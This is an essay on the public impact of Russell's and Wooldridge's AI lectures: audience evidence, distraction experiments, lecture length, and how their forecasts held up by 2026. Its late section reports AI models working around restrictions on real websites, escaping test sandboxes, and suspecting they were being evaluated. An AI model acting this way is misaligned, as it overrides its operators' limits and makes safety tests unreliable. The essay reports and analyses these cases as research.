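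In *The Reith Lectures on moral change*, the parents' campaign Smartphone Free Childhood recommended Bregman's lectures, including the one on AI, though it preferred the one on how to start a moral revolution. It found the series hopeful and full of parallels with its own work. Bregman had praised the movement to get phones out of schools, so he was encouraging people who already agreed with him, which a movement also needs, rather than persuading them.

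#### Why comments are not a sample

Nobody knows how many people had the same reaction and kept it to themselves. Suppose nine in ten of Wooldridge's 1.6 million viewers enjoyed the lectures, and one in 100,000 of these posted a comment. That would make about 14 favourable comments. If annoyed viewers were ten times as likely to post, the remaining 160,000 would produce 16 hostile ones. Most of the comments would then be hostile, even though 90 per cent of viewers had liked the series.

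The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Sardo and colleagues analysed tweets about the 2018 lectures and noticed that parents nearly always gave their children's ages, perhaps to show how studious the children were. They thought people tweeted partly to show that their family cared about science. Viewers without that attachment to science may have watched without tweeting.

Feedback from the theatre is also selective. In 2018, the evaluators handed out 863 cards and got 257 back, of which 254 were at least partly positive. For the 2023-24 report, the organisers chose to print a viewer's comment that called Wooldridge's lectures fantastic and well explained.

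### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Wooldridge complained in 2023 that talk of existential risk left no room for discussing the harms AI was already causing, and many others agreed. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords did not rule out a catastrophe. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, before the release of ChatGPT, had raised the same worry about distraction from present harms.

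If the critics are right, Russell could have done harm even if everything he said was true. He is a slightly odd target, because he devoted whole lectures to weapons and jobs and used social media as an example to introduce the control problem. But the critics could say that listeners remember what he said about human extinction better than what he said about warehouse workers.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps of one version of the distraction argument, which holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and that this distracts from present harms. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and probably for much of the talk as well. Even if the talk did bring in money, investors' enthusiasm needn't stop anyone from working on biased software. The paper accepts that technology executives who resist regulation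 and promise to regulate themselves could well be a distraction, but this doesn't show that warnings about extinction gave them their influence.

#### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract ordinary people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, to keep the quality of the writing the same across groups.

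Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If reading about extinction distracted people from present harms, those who had read about it should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
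|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February, US | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | June, US | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, US | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June, US | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, UK and US | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
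| Likelihood of present harms | June, US | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, UK and US | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | June, US | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi had planned to test 69 hypotheses. If the headlines had no effect, three or four of those tests would still produce p-values below 0.05 by chance, and the adjustment allows for this.

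The headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. They mostly either didn't change people's views of present harms or made people slightly more worried about them. In the June experiment, participants in every group rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

The exception is May's fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of present harms, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall did not recur in the June experiment, which had 4,800 participants to May's 3,000. A rough calculation from the June figures puts the true effect among Americans between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely for them. But half of May's participants were British, and the other two experiments had no British participants. The evidence is therefore a little weaker for the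 audience of a BBC lecture than the paper's title suggests.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post, took the experiments to mean that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Another reason this goes too far is that participants can rate every danger highly, but a minister has limited time to divide among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

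The charge about Russell's effect on his listeners is therefore weak. A charge about his effect on governments would need evidence about budgets and laws, and it would be very hard to separate the influence of four radio lectures from that of everything else ministers heard about AI.

### Trials of warnings about AI

The nearest thing to a trial of a Reith Lecture was an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 people's estimates, before and after the event, of the probability that AI would cause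 human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and 54 didn't change. The largest average rise, 12 points, was among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. The average rose by 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. It fell by 4 points among the ten self-described experts, but only two of them changed their answers.

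Newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares took this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It could equally mean that an hour with one persuasive speaker makes a difficult question feel easier than it is.

The study had no comparison group and no follow-up survey a month later, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. People who have just heard a speaker may want to give the answer he argued for, even anonymously. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and if those who were unimpressed were less likely to fill in the second, the results exaggerate the effect.

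These people had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their average estimate before Soares spoke was about 50 per cent. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16 per cent and a median of 5 per cent. Russell's listeners in 2021 included many more newcomers, who might have changed their views more, but also people who just happened to have the radio on.

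Someone who changes an estimate may still not act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the end of humanity with their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommended talking about everyday harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The team came from organisations that campaign or advise on public policy, so they wanted to know what would mobilise people rather than what would inform them.

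By that standard, Wooldridge's example of a teenager asking a chatbot about worrying symptoms is a better message than Russell's example of a machine that uses up the oxygen. But Russell also discussed other subjects, starting with social media and devoting his third lecture to jobs. If the larger danger is real, a campaign that mentions only the smaller ones may lead to laws that do nothing about it.

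### Why opinion polls cannot isolate the lectures

Ordinary opinion polls taken before and after the broadcasts would be unlikely to show whether the lectures changed public opinion. Suppose that 2 million people in Britain heard Russell and that he changed the minds of one in ten, which would be a remarkable success. RAJAR's figures imply a population of about 56 million aged 15 or over, so the share holding the new opinion would rise by about 0.36 percentage points. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. To detect this change, pollsters would have to question about 150,000 people before the lectures and another 150,000 afterwards.

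Even with polls of that size, researchers couldn't tell what had caused the change. Both Russell's lectures and the release of ChatGPT would fall between a survey from early 2021 and another from 2023. Wooldridge's lectures followed a year of headlines about AI and the summit at Bletchley Park. By 2026, most people answering a question about AI had used it, and their experience of it, their jobs and their children's homework must have influenced them far more than three programmes on BBC Four. Surveying viewers separately doesn't solve this, because people who watch a lecture on AI are probably already more interested in it.

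Differences between groups can also be much larger than any plausible effect of a lecture. In a 2023 poll, 70 per cent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40 per cent did. At Soares's talk, the figure was 93 per cent before he spoke and 96 per cent afterwards.

A broadcaster could avoid most of these problems by inviting a randomly chosen half of a sample to watch. Suppose that 30 per cent of the invited group watched, and 2 per cent of the others. If, three months later, the invited group were 1.4 points more likely to call AI a serious risk, the lecture would have persuaded about 5 per cent of those who watched because of the invitation (1.4 divided by 0.28). ChatGPT and the headlines would have affected both groups equally. The experiment would need about 20,000 people, nearly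 twice as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited, and the BBC would have to plan it before the lectures went out.

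## What an hour-long lecture allowed that a short talk did not

In April 2017, more than four years before his Reith Lectures, Russell explained his remedy in a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*. The talk lasts 17 minutes and 35 seconds, including applause and two questions from the host. The BBC gave him four programmes of about 58 minutes each. The speaker and the theory are the same, so comparing the talk with the lectures is a reasonable way to see what the extra time allowed, though an imperfect one because Russell wrote *Human Compatible* in between.

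### Russell's TED talk

Russell spoke for about fifteen and a half minutes at TED. Keith Scott timed Russell's Manchester Reith Lecture at almost 43 minutes. If the other three Reith Lectures were as long, Russell lectured on the BBC for about two hours and 50 minutes, eleven times as long as at TED. A time-stamped transcript of the TED talk shows how he divided his time there.

| Part of the TED talk | Approximate length |
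|---|---|
| Progress in AI, its benefits, and the fear of machines cleverer than people | 3 min 20 s |
| Machines with the wrong objective | 2 min 40 s |
| The three principles | 1 min 35 s |
| Why an uncertain robot allows people to switch it off | 2 min |
| Why human preferences are hard to learn and to combine | 4 min 25 s |
| Reasons for optimism, and a summary | 1 min 30 s |
| Two questions from the host | 1 min 50 s |

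This roughly matches the first and last Reith Lectures, without the two in the middle. Russell compressed some of it very well when he told the audience that if they remembered one thing, it should be that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Anyone who remembers that line can work out why a machine with a fixed objective would disable its off switch.

Russell also used two jokes to explain, in under two minutes, why it is hard for a machine to serve many people. In one, a man who has forgotten his wedding anniversary has a meeting with the secretary-general that evening, so his digital assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. In the other, a hungry man asks his robot to make dinner, and the robot replies that people in South Sudan need it more and leaves. A machine that serves only its owner's household will harm strangers, while one that gives everyone's needs equal weight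 may be no use to its owner. Russell offered no solution, but the audience could see that one would have to avoid both problems.

Russell explained the mathematics less well. He said that, "with suitable use of Greek symbols", researchers could prove that people are better off with a robot of this kind than without it. He didn't mention the theorem's assumptions in the talk, and a viewer could easily have concluded that mathematicians had settled the matter. More time may not have fixed this. BBC Radio 4's notes on the Newcastle lecture describe machines willing to be switched off and don't mention any conditions either, though programme notes are short and he may well have explained them on air.

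In his TED talk, Russell didn't mention social media, which was his main present-day example in London. Instead he imagined a domestic robot that finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat, because it doesn't know that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. This example is funnier than a recommendation algorithm but does less to show that the problem already exists. The difference may be due more to the talk's date than its length, since public worry about social media's effect on politics was still fairly new in April 2017.

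### Weapons and work

Russell's profile on TED's website named autonomous weapons as one of his concerns, but he didn't discuss them in his TED talk. A short format can cover weapons fairly easily if it covers nothing else, as his seven-minute film *Slaughterbots* did. But the film could only show why such weapons are frightening, while in his Manchester lecture he could also argue that a ban was feasible.

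A speaker can mention many subjects in much less than four hours. In the World Economic Forum's video interview *What is AI?*, Russell defined AI and discussed jobs, ocean acidification, social media and his three principles. The transcript is roughly 3,000 words, or about 20 minutes of speech. He cited Aristotle's remark that if looms could weave and lyres could play by themselves, nobody would need workers. He also described a 2015 dinner in Davos that was supposed to be about the digital economy, where several distinguished economists stood up one after another to talk about AI and unemployment instead. And he compared algorithms with medicines, which nobody regulated until bad ones had killed or injured hundreds of thousands of people.

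But he covered the off switch in a few sentences, and the only weapon he mentioned was a tank, which he gave as an example of something an AI system might control. In the published questions, people all asked him to explain something, and no one challenged what he had just said.

Russell's discussion of work best shows what he gained from having a whole programme. In the interview, he relied on a thought experiment in which everyone has a twin who will work for nothing. It takes one sentence to explain, but it describes a world in which machines can already do everything. In Edinburgh, he used the example of a paintbrush, which takes several steps to explain. This longer argument is more useful because it covers the decades in which machines do only part of the work.

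### Questions from the audience

At TED, the host, Chris Anderson, asked Russell two questions while the crew set up for the next speaker. He wanted to know what would stop a superintelligent robot from reading that knowledge is better than ignorance and rewriting its own goals. Russell replied in less than 40 seconds that the machine was supposed to learn more about people's objectives, and that it would become more certain only as it became more correct. Ryan Carey attacked that claim the same year with his example of the mistyped sign. Anderson had found one of the weakest points in the theory, but there was no time to discuss it further.

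Anderson then asked why engineers couldn't build in a rule that the robot always obeys anyone who tries to switch it off. Russell called this a terrible idea and used the off-switch paper's example of a small child alone in a self-driving car. He said that the more rational the person is, the more willing the robot should be to let them use the switch. The person's rationality is one of the assumptions he had left out when he mentioned the theorem, and the audience heard about it only because Anderson asked.

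The BBC planned for questions and gave them about a quarter of each programme, if Manchester was typical. The ten audience members who spoke there used about seven of those 15 minutes, leaving eight for everything else. Even if Anita Anand had said nothing, Russell's replies would have averaged less than 50 seconds per speaker, not much longer than his replies to Anderson.

In an hour he could take more questions, but he didn't have much more time to answer each one. The variety of questioners was useful, because an air commodore knows things about weapons that a conference host does not. But a questioner who gets only one turn with the microphone can't easily object that the answer missed the point.

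In February 2021 Russell debated Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, on whether the quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). A debate is better for challenging a weak answer, because an opponent can return to it repeatedly. But the speaker has less control over the order of the argument, which matters a good deal when the audience has never heard it before.

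### The companion programmes

Radio 4 gave the subject nearly two more hours in *Rutherford and Fry on Living with AI* (Curious Cases, 2021), four programmes in which Adam Rutherford and Hannah Fry discussed each lecture with guests. The second and third programmes, each about 28 minutes long, are dated 8 and 15 December, the days Radio 4 broadcast the lectures on weapons and work.

The format gave other experts the time that Russell's questioners lacked. In the first programme, according to the BBC, the author and podcaster Azeem Azhar and the AI scholar Kate Crawford helped work out what people mean by AI and whether it could change society as much as electricity did. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, who specialises in the future of warfare, was the guest on weapons. Curious Cases lists some of the questions for that programme, including who would be responsible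 if a faulty weapon killed a civilian and whether a ban is possible. Half an hour with Franke partly answers Scott's complaint that a campaigner was chosen as speaker, at least for people who listened to both programmes.

The third programme left the question of work more open than Russell had. BBC Radio 4's notes mention both the economists who expect mass unemployment and those who hope that people will escape tedious jobs and find meaning elsewhere.

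The fourth, with Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute and Brian Christian, author of *The Alignment Problem*, was about how to build a machine that does the right thing. The questions in the notes from The Curious Cases of Rutherford & Fry are whether such a machine needs a very long list of rules or a set of broad moral principles, and whose morals to choose. Russell's answer to the second question was nobody's. The guests may have explained this, but the notes show how easily his proposal turns back into the more familiar idea of programming a robot with good values.

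### What demonstrations cost the Christmas Lectures

Wooldridge spent much of his time on things that a short talk has no room for. A demonstration like the penguin tank, with seven trials of 30 seconds each, would last three and a half minutes, which is a fifth of a TED talk but only 6 per cent of a Christmas Lecture. Viewers would have watched a machine learn, which is better than hearing that machines can learn, but the demonstration would have taught them nothing about networks with more than one layer.

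Guests also took up time. The Royal Institution names ten contributors to the third lecture, and if each had three minutes, together they filled half the programme.

Wooldridge's Turing Lecture is the best guide to what the television series left out, because he gave it in the same building in the same month. Without the robot dog and the many guests, he had time for the reasoning about general AI and consciousness that hardly appears in summaries of the series. His use of the hour doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because the television lectures were for schoolchildren who had been promised an explosion and a robot dog.

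### Length, attention and learning

Teachers have long heard that lectures should be short. *Conference Didactic Planning and Structure*, a guide for people who train emergency doctors, describes a classic study in which medical students' attention peaked after 10 to 15 minutes and then fell steadily. The study recommended stopping after 25 to 30 minutes. By that standard, Russell's TED talk was a sensible length and his Manchester lecture was at least 12 minutes too long. Online viewers seem to be even less patient. SUNY's *How Long Should Instructional Videos Be?* cites an analysis of more than 6.9 million viewing sessions in online courses, in which engagement fell sharply for videos longer than six minutes.

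Engagement and learning are different, however. The guide for emergency doctors also reports that a comparison of 20-minute and 50-minute lectures, close to the lengths of Russell's two formats, found no significant difference in how much people learned and retained. *Long Enough to Reach the Ground*, a short brief in a Harvard repository, calls the evidence on the best length for a video inconclusive.

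Newer work has done little to change that. *Designing for Attention* (2026) randomly assigned 68 students to watch either four one-minute videos or a single eight-minute video with the same content. The students who saw the short videos were more engaged and more satisfied, but the two groups did not differ significantly in what they remembered, including a week later. With about 34 students in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was fairly large, about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and even the longer video was half the length of a TED talk.

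#### Wandering minds

Researchers often measure attention by interrupting people during a task to ask whether they were thinking about something else. *Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (2025) combined almost half a million such answers from more than 10,000 people. The longer a task went on, the more often their minds wandered. *Distracted while learning* (Sigle, 2025), an article on a review of 134 studies, reports that learners' minds wander for about a third of their learning time.

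Live lectures may be an exception. *Are Your Students Paying Attention?* (Wammes, 2016) described three studies in real university courses, in which students pressed a button to report whether their minds had wandered. They reported mind-wandering about a third of the time, more than half of it on purpose, but no more often at the end of a lecture than at the beginning. Wammes and his colleagues then showed a recording of one of the lectures to new people in a laboratory, whose minds wandered more and more as it went on, whether or not they were taking the course. Kane (2021) noted that most studies of classes had found an increase in mind-wandering over time, but that several recent ones had not.

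If broadcasting works in the same way, the people in the hall in Manchester could have stayed attentive for 43 minutes while the minds of those at home wandered. Even then, a long lecture can get more across than a short talk, though less efficiently, if the speaker has enough to say. Suppose a listener pays attention for 80 per cent of the time at the start of the lecture, and that this falls steadily to 50 per cent by the end. The listener takes in the equivalent of 28 minutes. In a talk of fifteen and a half minutes, with attention falling at the same rate, the listener takes in less than 12. Wammes also found that a 10 per cent increase in mind wandering went with a final grade only about 2.3 per cent lower.

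#### Breaks and changes of activity

Sharpe, Trotter and Hale (2025), in *Sustaining student concentration*, tested whether breaks help by following 253 students at a British university through a course of 90-minute seminars. Some seminars had a single ten-minute break in the middle, and others had a 90-second break every ten minutes. A quiz at the end had one question about each of the 12 slides. Students averaged 65 per cent with the short breaks and 56 per cent with the single break.

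In the seminars with one break, students got 40 per cent of answers right for the slide just before the break, 71 per cent for the slide just after it and 55 per cent for the next. These are averages over many seminars, so one easy slide is unlikely to explain the jump. But the students had learned in the first week that short breaks were supposed to help, which may have affected how hard they tried. The published timings also don't quite add up, because 12 slides at about ten minutes each would take two hours.

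Russell's listeners got their first real change after about 43 minutes, when the questions began, while Wooldridge's viewers got a new guest, prop or animal every few minutes. Sharpe and colleagues also cite earlier advice to change what students are doing every 10 to 15 minutes, which the Christmas Lectures do almost by tradition. But their experiment supports the television format only indirectly, because viewers have to follow a demonstration and so don't get a rest.

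#### Listening while doing something else

Many radio listeners are also cooking or driving. *The impact of driving versus undistracted listening on podcast knowledge acquisition* (2025) tested how much 19 junior doctors and 22 undergraduates learned from medical podcasts at a desk and in a driving simulator. Tests straight afterwards and a month later showed no significant difference between the two settings. On the immediate test, participants did slightly better after simulated driving in the country than in the city. These results are encouraging for Radio 4, although volunteers in an experiment probably listen more closely than someone cooking at home.

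Interest may matter more to listeners than to readers. *The way we encounter reading material influences how frequently we mind wander* reported that people who found a text dull tended to let their minds wander more. This link was strongest when they listened to the text, though the difference between listening and reading may have been due to chance.

In 1949, the year after the first Reith Lectures, Joe Trenaman of the BBC's Further Education Department played recorded talks, mostly on science, to listeners and asked them to write down everything they could remember. Jones reports in *Joe Trenaman's Investigation of BBC Listeners' Understanding of Science* that the most interested listeners were those who could only just follow a talk, and that those who understood it best were not the ones who enjoyed it most. Robin Pomeroy, who interviewed Russell for a World Economic Forum podcast,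 told him that after the Reith Lectures "I feel like I'm an expert in it now". Pomeroy was presumably being polite, but Trenaman's results suggest that a listener can feel this way without having understood very much.

#### Who finishes a long lecture

Nearly all of this research is about students, who have to attend or expect a test. Nobody has to finish a Reith Lecture, and the people who do are probably keener than those who watch a short talk because a friend sent it. Suppose 100 people take a quiz on AI before hearing anything. The 20 who are keen on the subject average 8 out of 10, and the other 80 average 4. All of them finish a short talk, but only the 20 keen people and ten of the others finish a long series. If nobody learns anything from either, those who finished the talk will average 4.8 on the same quiz and those who finished the series 6.7, so it would appear that people learned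 nearly two points' worth more from the series.

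## How the lecturers' predictions compare with events up to 2026

Russell was right that autonomous weapons would spread. He was also optimistic about a treaty to ban them, but governments had not agreed on one by December 2026. Most of the other forecasts, his and Wooldridge's, are harder to judge, because a forecast can be wrong even when the argument behind it is sound, or right for a poor reason. For example, if a doctor tells a smoker that he will be dead by 60 and he lives to 61, the forecast was wrong, but smoking is still just as bad for him.

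### General-purpose AI

In December 2021 Russell told his London audience that general-purpose AI was a long way off, and soon afterwards he guessed that it would arrive after 2045. He thought more data and computing power would not be enough without breakthroughs, for instance in making decisions over long periods and in building new knowledge on old.

AI has since done a good deal of both in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to the New York Times' *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Computer scientists had relied on that hypothesis, which concerns how long a computer needs to solve a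 well-known logic problem, to argue that many other problems were hard. The same month, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* described how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, had spent 24 days turning a human proof of about 15,000 pages into a form that a computer could check. They found mistakes in the published version as they worked.

Mathematics is a favourable test for AI, though, because it shares some of the features that Russell thought made Go easier than real life. A proof can take far more steps than a game of Go, but the rules are known and a computer can check the result. Someone running a hospital has neither advantage. So these results are strong evidence against Russell's doubts about long reasoning and new knowledge, but much weaker evidence that AI can do everything people do.

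In February 2026, three months before the Erdős result, Russell still thought general-purpose AI was several major breakthroughs away. He said so on a podcast and called the current approach "fundamentally impoverished", according to Stellar Moments' *We're Still Several Major Breakthroughs Away from AGI* (2026). He also warned of a speculative bubble and put the investment in AI at 50 times that in the Manhattan Project, as reported in Infinity Compliance's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*. Russell had always liked John McCarthy's recipe for AI, which was 1.7 Einsteins followed by 0.3 of a Manhattan Project. By Russell's estimate, companies are now supplying more than 160 times the money McCarthy asked for, but he thinks the Einstein-level breakthroughs are still missing.

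Wooldridge better understood what spending could achieve. He told an Alan Turing Institute audience in December 2023 that with neural networks "bigger is better", and that companies were therefore using ten times more data and computing power. He found this crude and would have preferred the advances to come from core science. Size was not the whole explanation, however. He pointed out that language models also used a new structure, which Google researchers had published in 2017.

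The notes for a 2025 podcast interview with Russell, The Diary Of A CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, are poor evidence that he had brought forward his estimate of when general-purpose AI will arrive. They list "how it could replace humans by 2030" among the topics, but that is the host's wording, and two months later Russell was talking about missing breakthroughs.

His argument for preparing has held up better than his reasons for expecting a long wait, because it never depended on a date. He said that nobody could tell how long the breakthroughs would take. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a guest in Wooldridge's second Christmas Lecture, said at an event that people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Hassabis sells AI, so he has an interest in saying this. Still, two people who know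 the field well disagreed this widely within four months of each other, so waiting until the danger is obvious seems unwise.

### Machines that work around restrictions

Russell's claim that machines pursue narrow objectives in unwanted ways now has support from an AI developer. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

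One would expect this behaviour from Russell's coffee-fetching machine, which treats anything between it and the coffee as an obstacle. The cause is harder to identify than it was for the family with the heating controller, who could read the objective they had written and see what was missing. Developers shape a language model's behaviour by training it on vast numbers of examples and ratings, so there is no single sentence to correct.

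The episode supports the first half of Russell's London argument, that a capable machine may use means its owners would object to. It offers little evidence for the second half, that people could then no longer stop it, because Claude did not prevent Anthropic from cutting off the internet access and continuing to investigate.

Later models have also done better on some tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reported that Mythos 5.2 used something from outside a test environment in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately made the environment easy to leave. Steven Pinker, who trusted engineers to fix such faults, could cite that fall as evidence. But according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, an early version of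 Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring when the system suspects it is being tested.

Russell told Pinker in 2020 that he expected early warnings, followed by strict limits on development if nobody could find a remedy. The warnings have come, but strict limits have only been proposed. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed letting governments block risky training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. According to the notes for his podcast interview, Russell thinks only an AI catastrophe on a nuclear scale would wake people up. If the host summarised him fairly, he no longer expects ordinary warnings to be enough.

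### Autonomous weapons and the treaty

In Manchester, Russell said that people could already buy autonomous weapons, and he expected small ones to spread like rifles. Five years later, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes autonomous weapons as a reality and says they are spreading fast. Farge (2026) reported growing alarm over their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. The Russian ambassador who scolded Russell in 2017 had said such weapons were 25 or 30 years away, meaning 2042 at the earliest.

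The Red Cross wants a treaty, so it has a reason to stress how far the weapons have spread, and its appeal doesn't give their number or prices. The weapons also vary in autonomy. A drone that steers itself for the last few hundred metres is much less autonomous than one that chooses its victims. Russell's forecast about spread has done well, but his worst case, in which a container-load of tiny drones kills a city's men, hasn't happened, so his forecast about mass killing remains untested.

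Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons has grown. Russell's essay mentioned 30 countries in favour. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to begin negotiating from an existing draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. By the middle of the decisive conference in November 2026, the coalition counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The official expert group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

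The conference ended on 21 November with a promise to develop new rules within two years, but members left open whether those rules would be legally binding. Farge reported that the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding rules, and that Russian objections about procedure had forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. All 128 members of the convention must agree, so any one of them can block a decision.

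Russell had hoped that self-interest would persuade the great powers to give up autonomous weapons, as it persuaded Nixon to give up biological weapons in 1969. The comparison looks weaker now, because Nixon renounced something the United States could easily do without. A government whose army relies on autonomous drones, or expects to face them in its next war, would be giving up much more. The ICRC similarly argues that governments banned blinding lasers before armies had begun to use them widely, and that they have nearly lost the chance to do the same with autonomous weapons.

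Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to consider negotiating outside the convention. Supporters of a land mine ban took that route in the 1990s and got a treaty, though neither the United States nor Russia joined it. The current draft would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and would restrict the places, times and targets for using the rest. That would outlaw the small drones Russell feared most and might still allow autonomous submarines, much like the compromise in his essay. A treaty is still possible, but negotiators are not discussing the complete ban he was optimistic about in Manchester.

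### Work

Russell told his Edinburgh audience that general-purpose AI would reduce employment in virtually every sector. By his own account, general-purpose AI hasn't arrived, so his prediction isn't contradicted by most people still having jobs. His paintbrush argument, which also covers the years before it arrives, allows employment in a trade to rise before it falls.

Programming is the obvious trade to watch. According to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent, more than 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work and thought it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Such speed could end many jobs, but it may also lead companies to rewrite software they could never have afforded to rewrite before, just as ordinary households began to hire painters when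 brushes got wider.

Students seem pessimistic about jobs in computing. Undergraduate enrolment in the subject at American universities fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, Business Standard reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*. But enrolment reflects what 18-year-olds and their parents believe about jobs, and that belief may come from the headlines.

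AI seems to be raising productivity in science. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. By making hypotheses easier to produce, AI had created more testing work. In November, the economist Jason Furman wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that signs of higher productivity across the whole economy were "debatable and not large".

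For physical jobs, Russell thought that a robot able to pick up any object would replace millions of warehouse workers almost at once. Robots and Startups' *AI Expert Doesn't Worry About a Robot Takeover*, a 2026 newsletter, links to news of humanoid robots handling packages and to a Reuters poll in which one in three Japanese firms were using or considering AI robots. That figure includes firms that were only considering robots, so the share using them may be much smaller. In an interview in Munich in January 2026, Russell argued that AI might soon replace chief executives too, and Bomke (2026) took the headline *It's time to get rid of the CEO* from that argument.

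### Shutdown and the race between companies

Russell said in Newcastle that companies would have a strong financial interest in machines that accept being switched off. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than get round the rules to finish it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or come under someone else's influence (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). He wanted an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task.

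This is the kind of commercial motive Russell had in mind, but Microsoft's method differs from his. In an assistance game, the machine accepts shutdown because it is unsure what people want, whereas Microsoft's draft simply requires it to. Ryan Carey, who wanted a switch that would work even when the rest of the system was wrong, might approve of the aim, though a rule learned in training is very different from the small, checkable module he proposed. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version from 2027.

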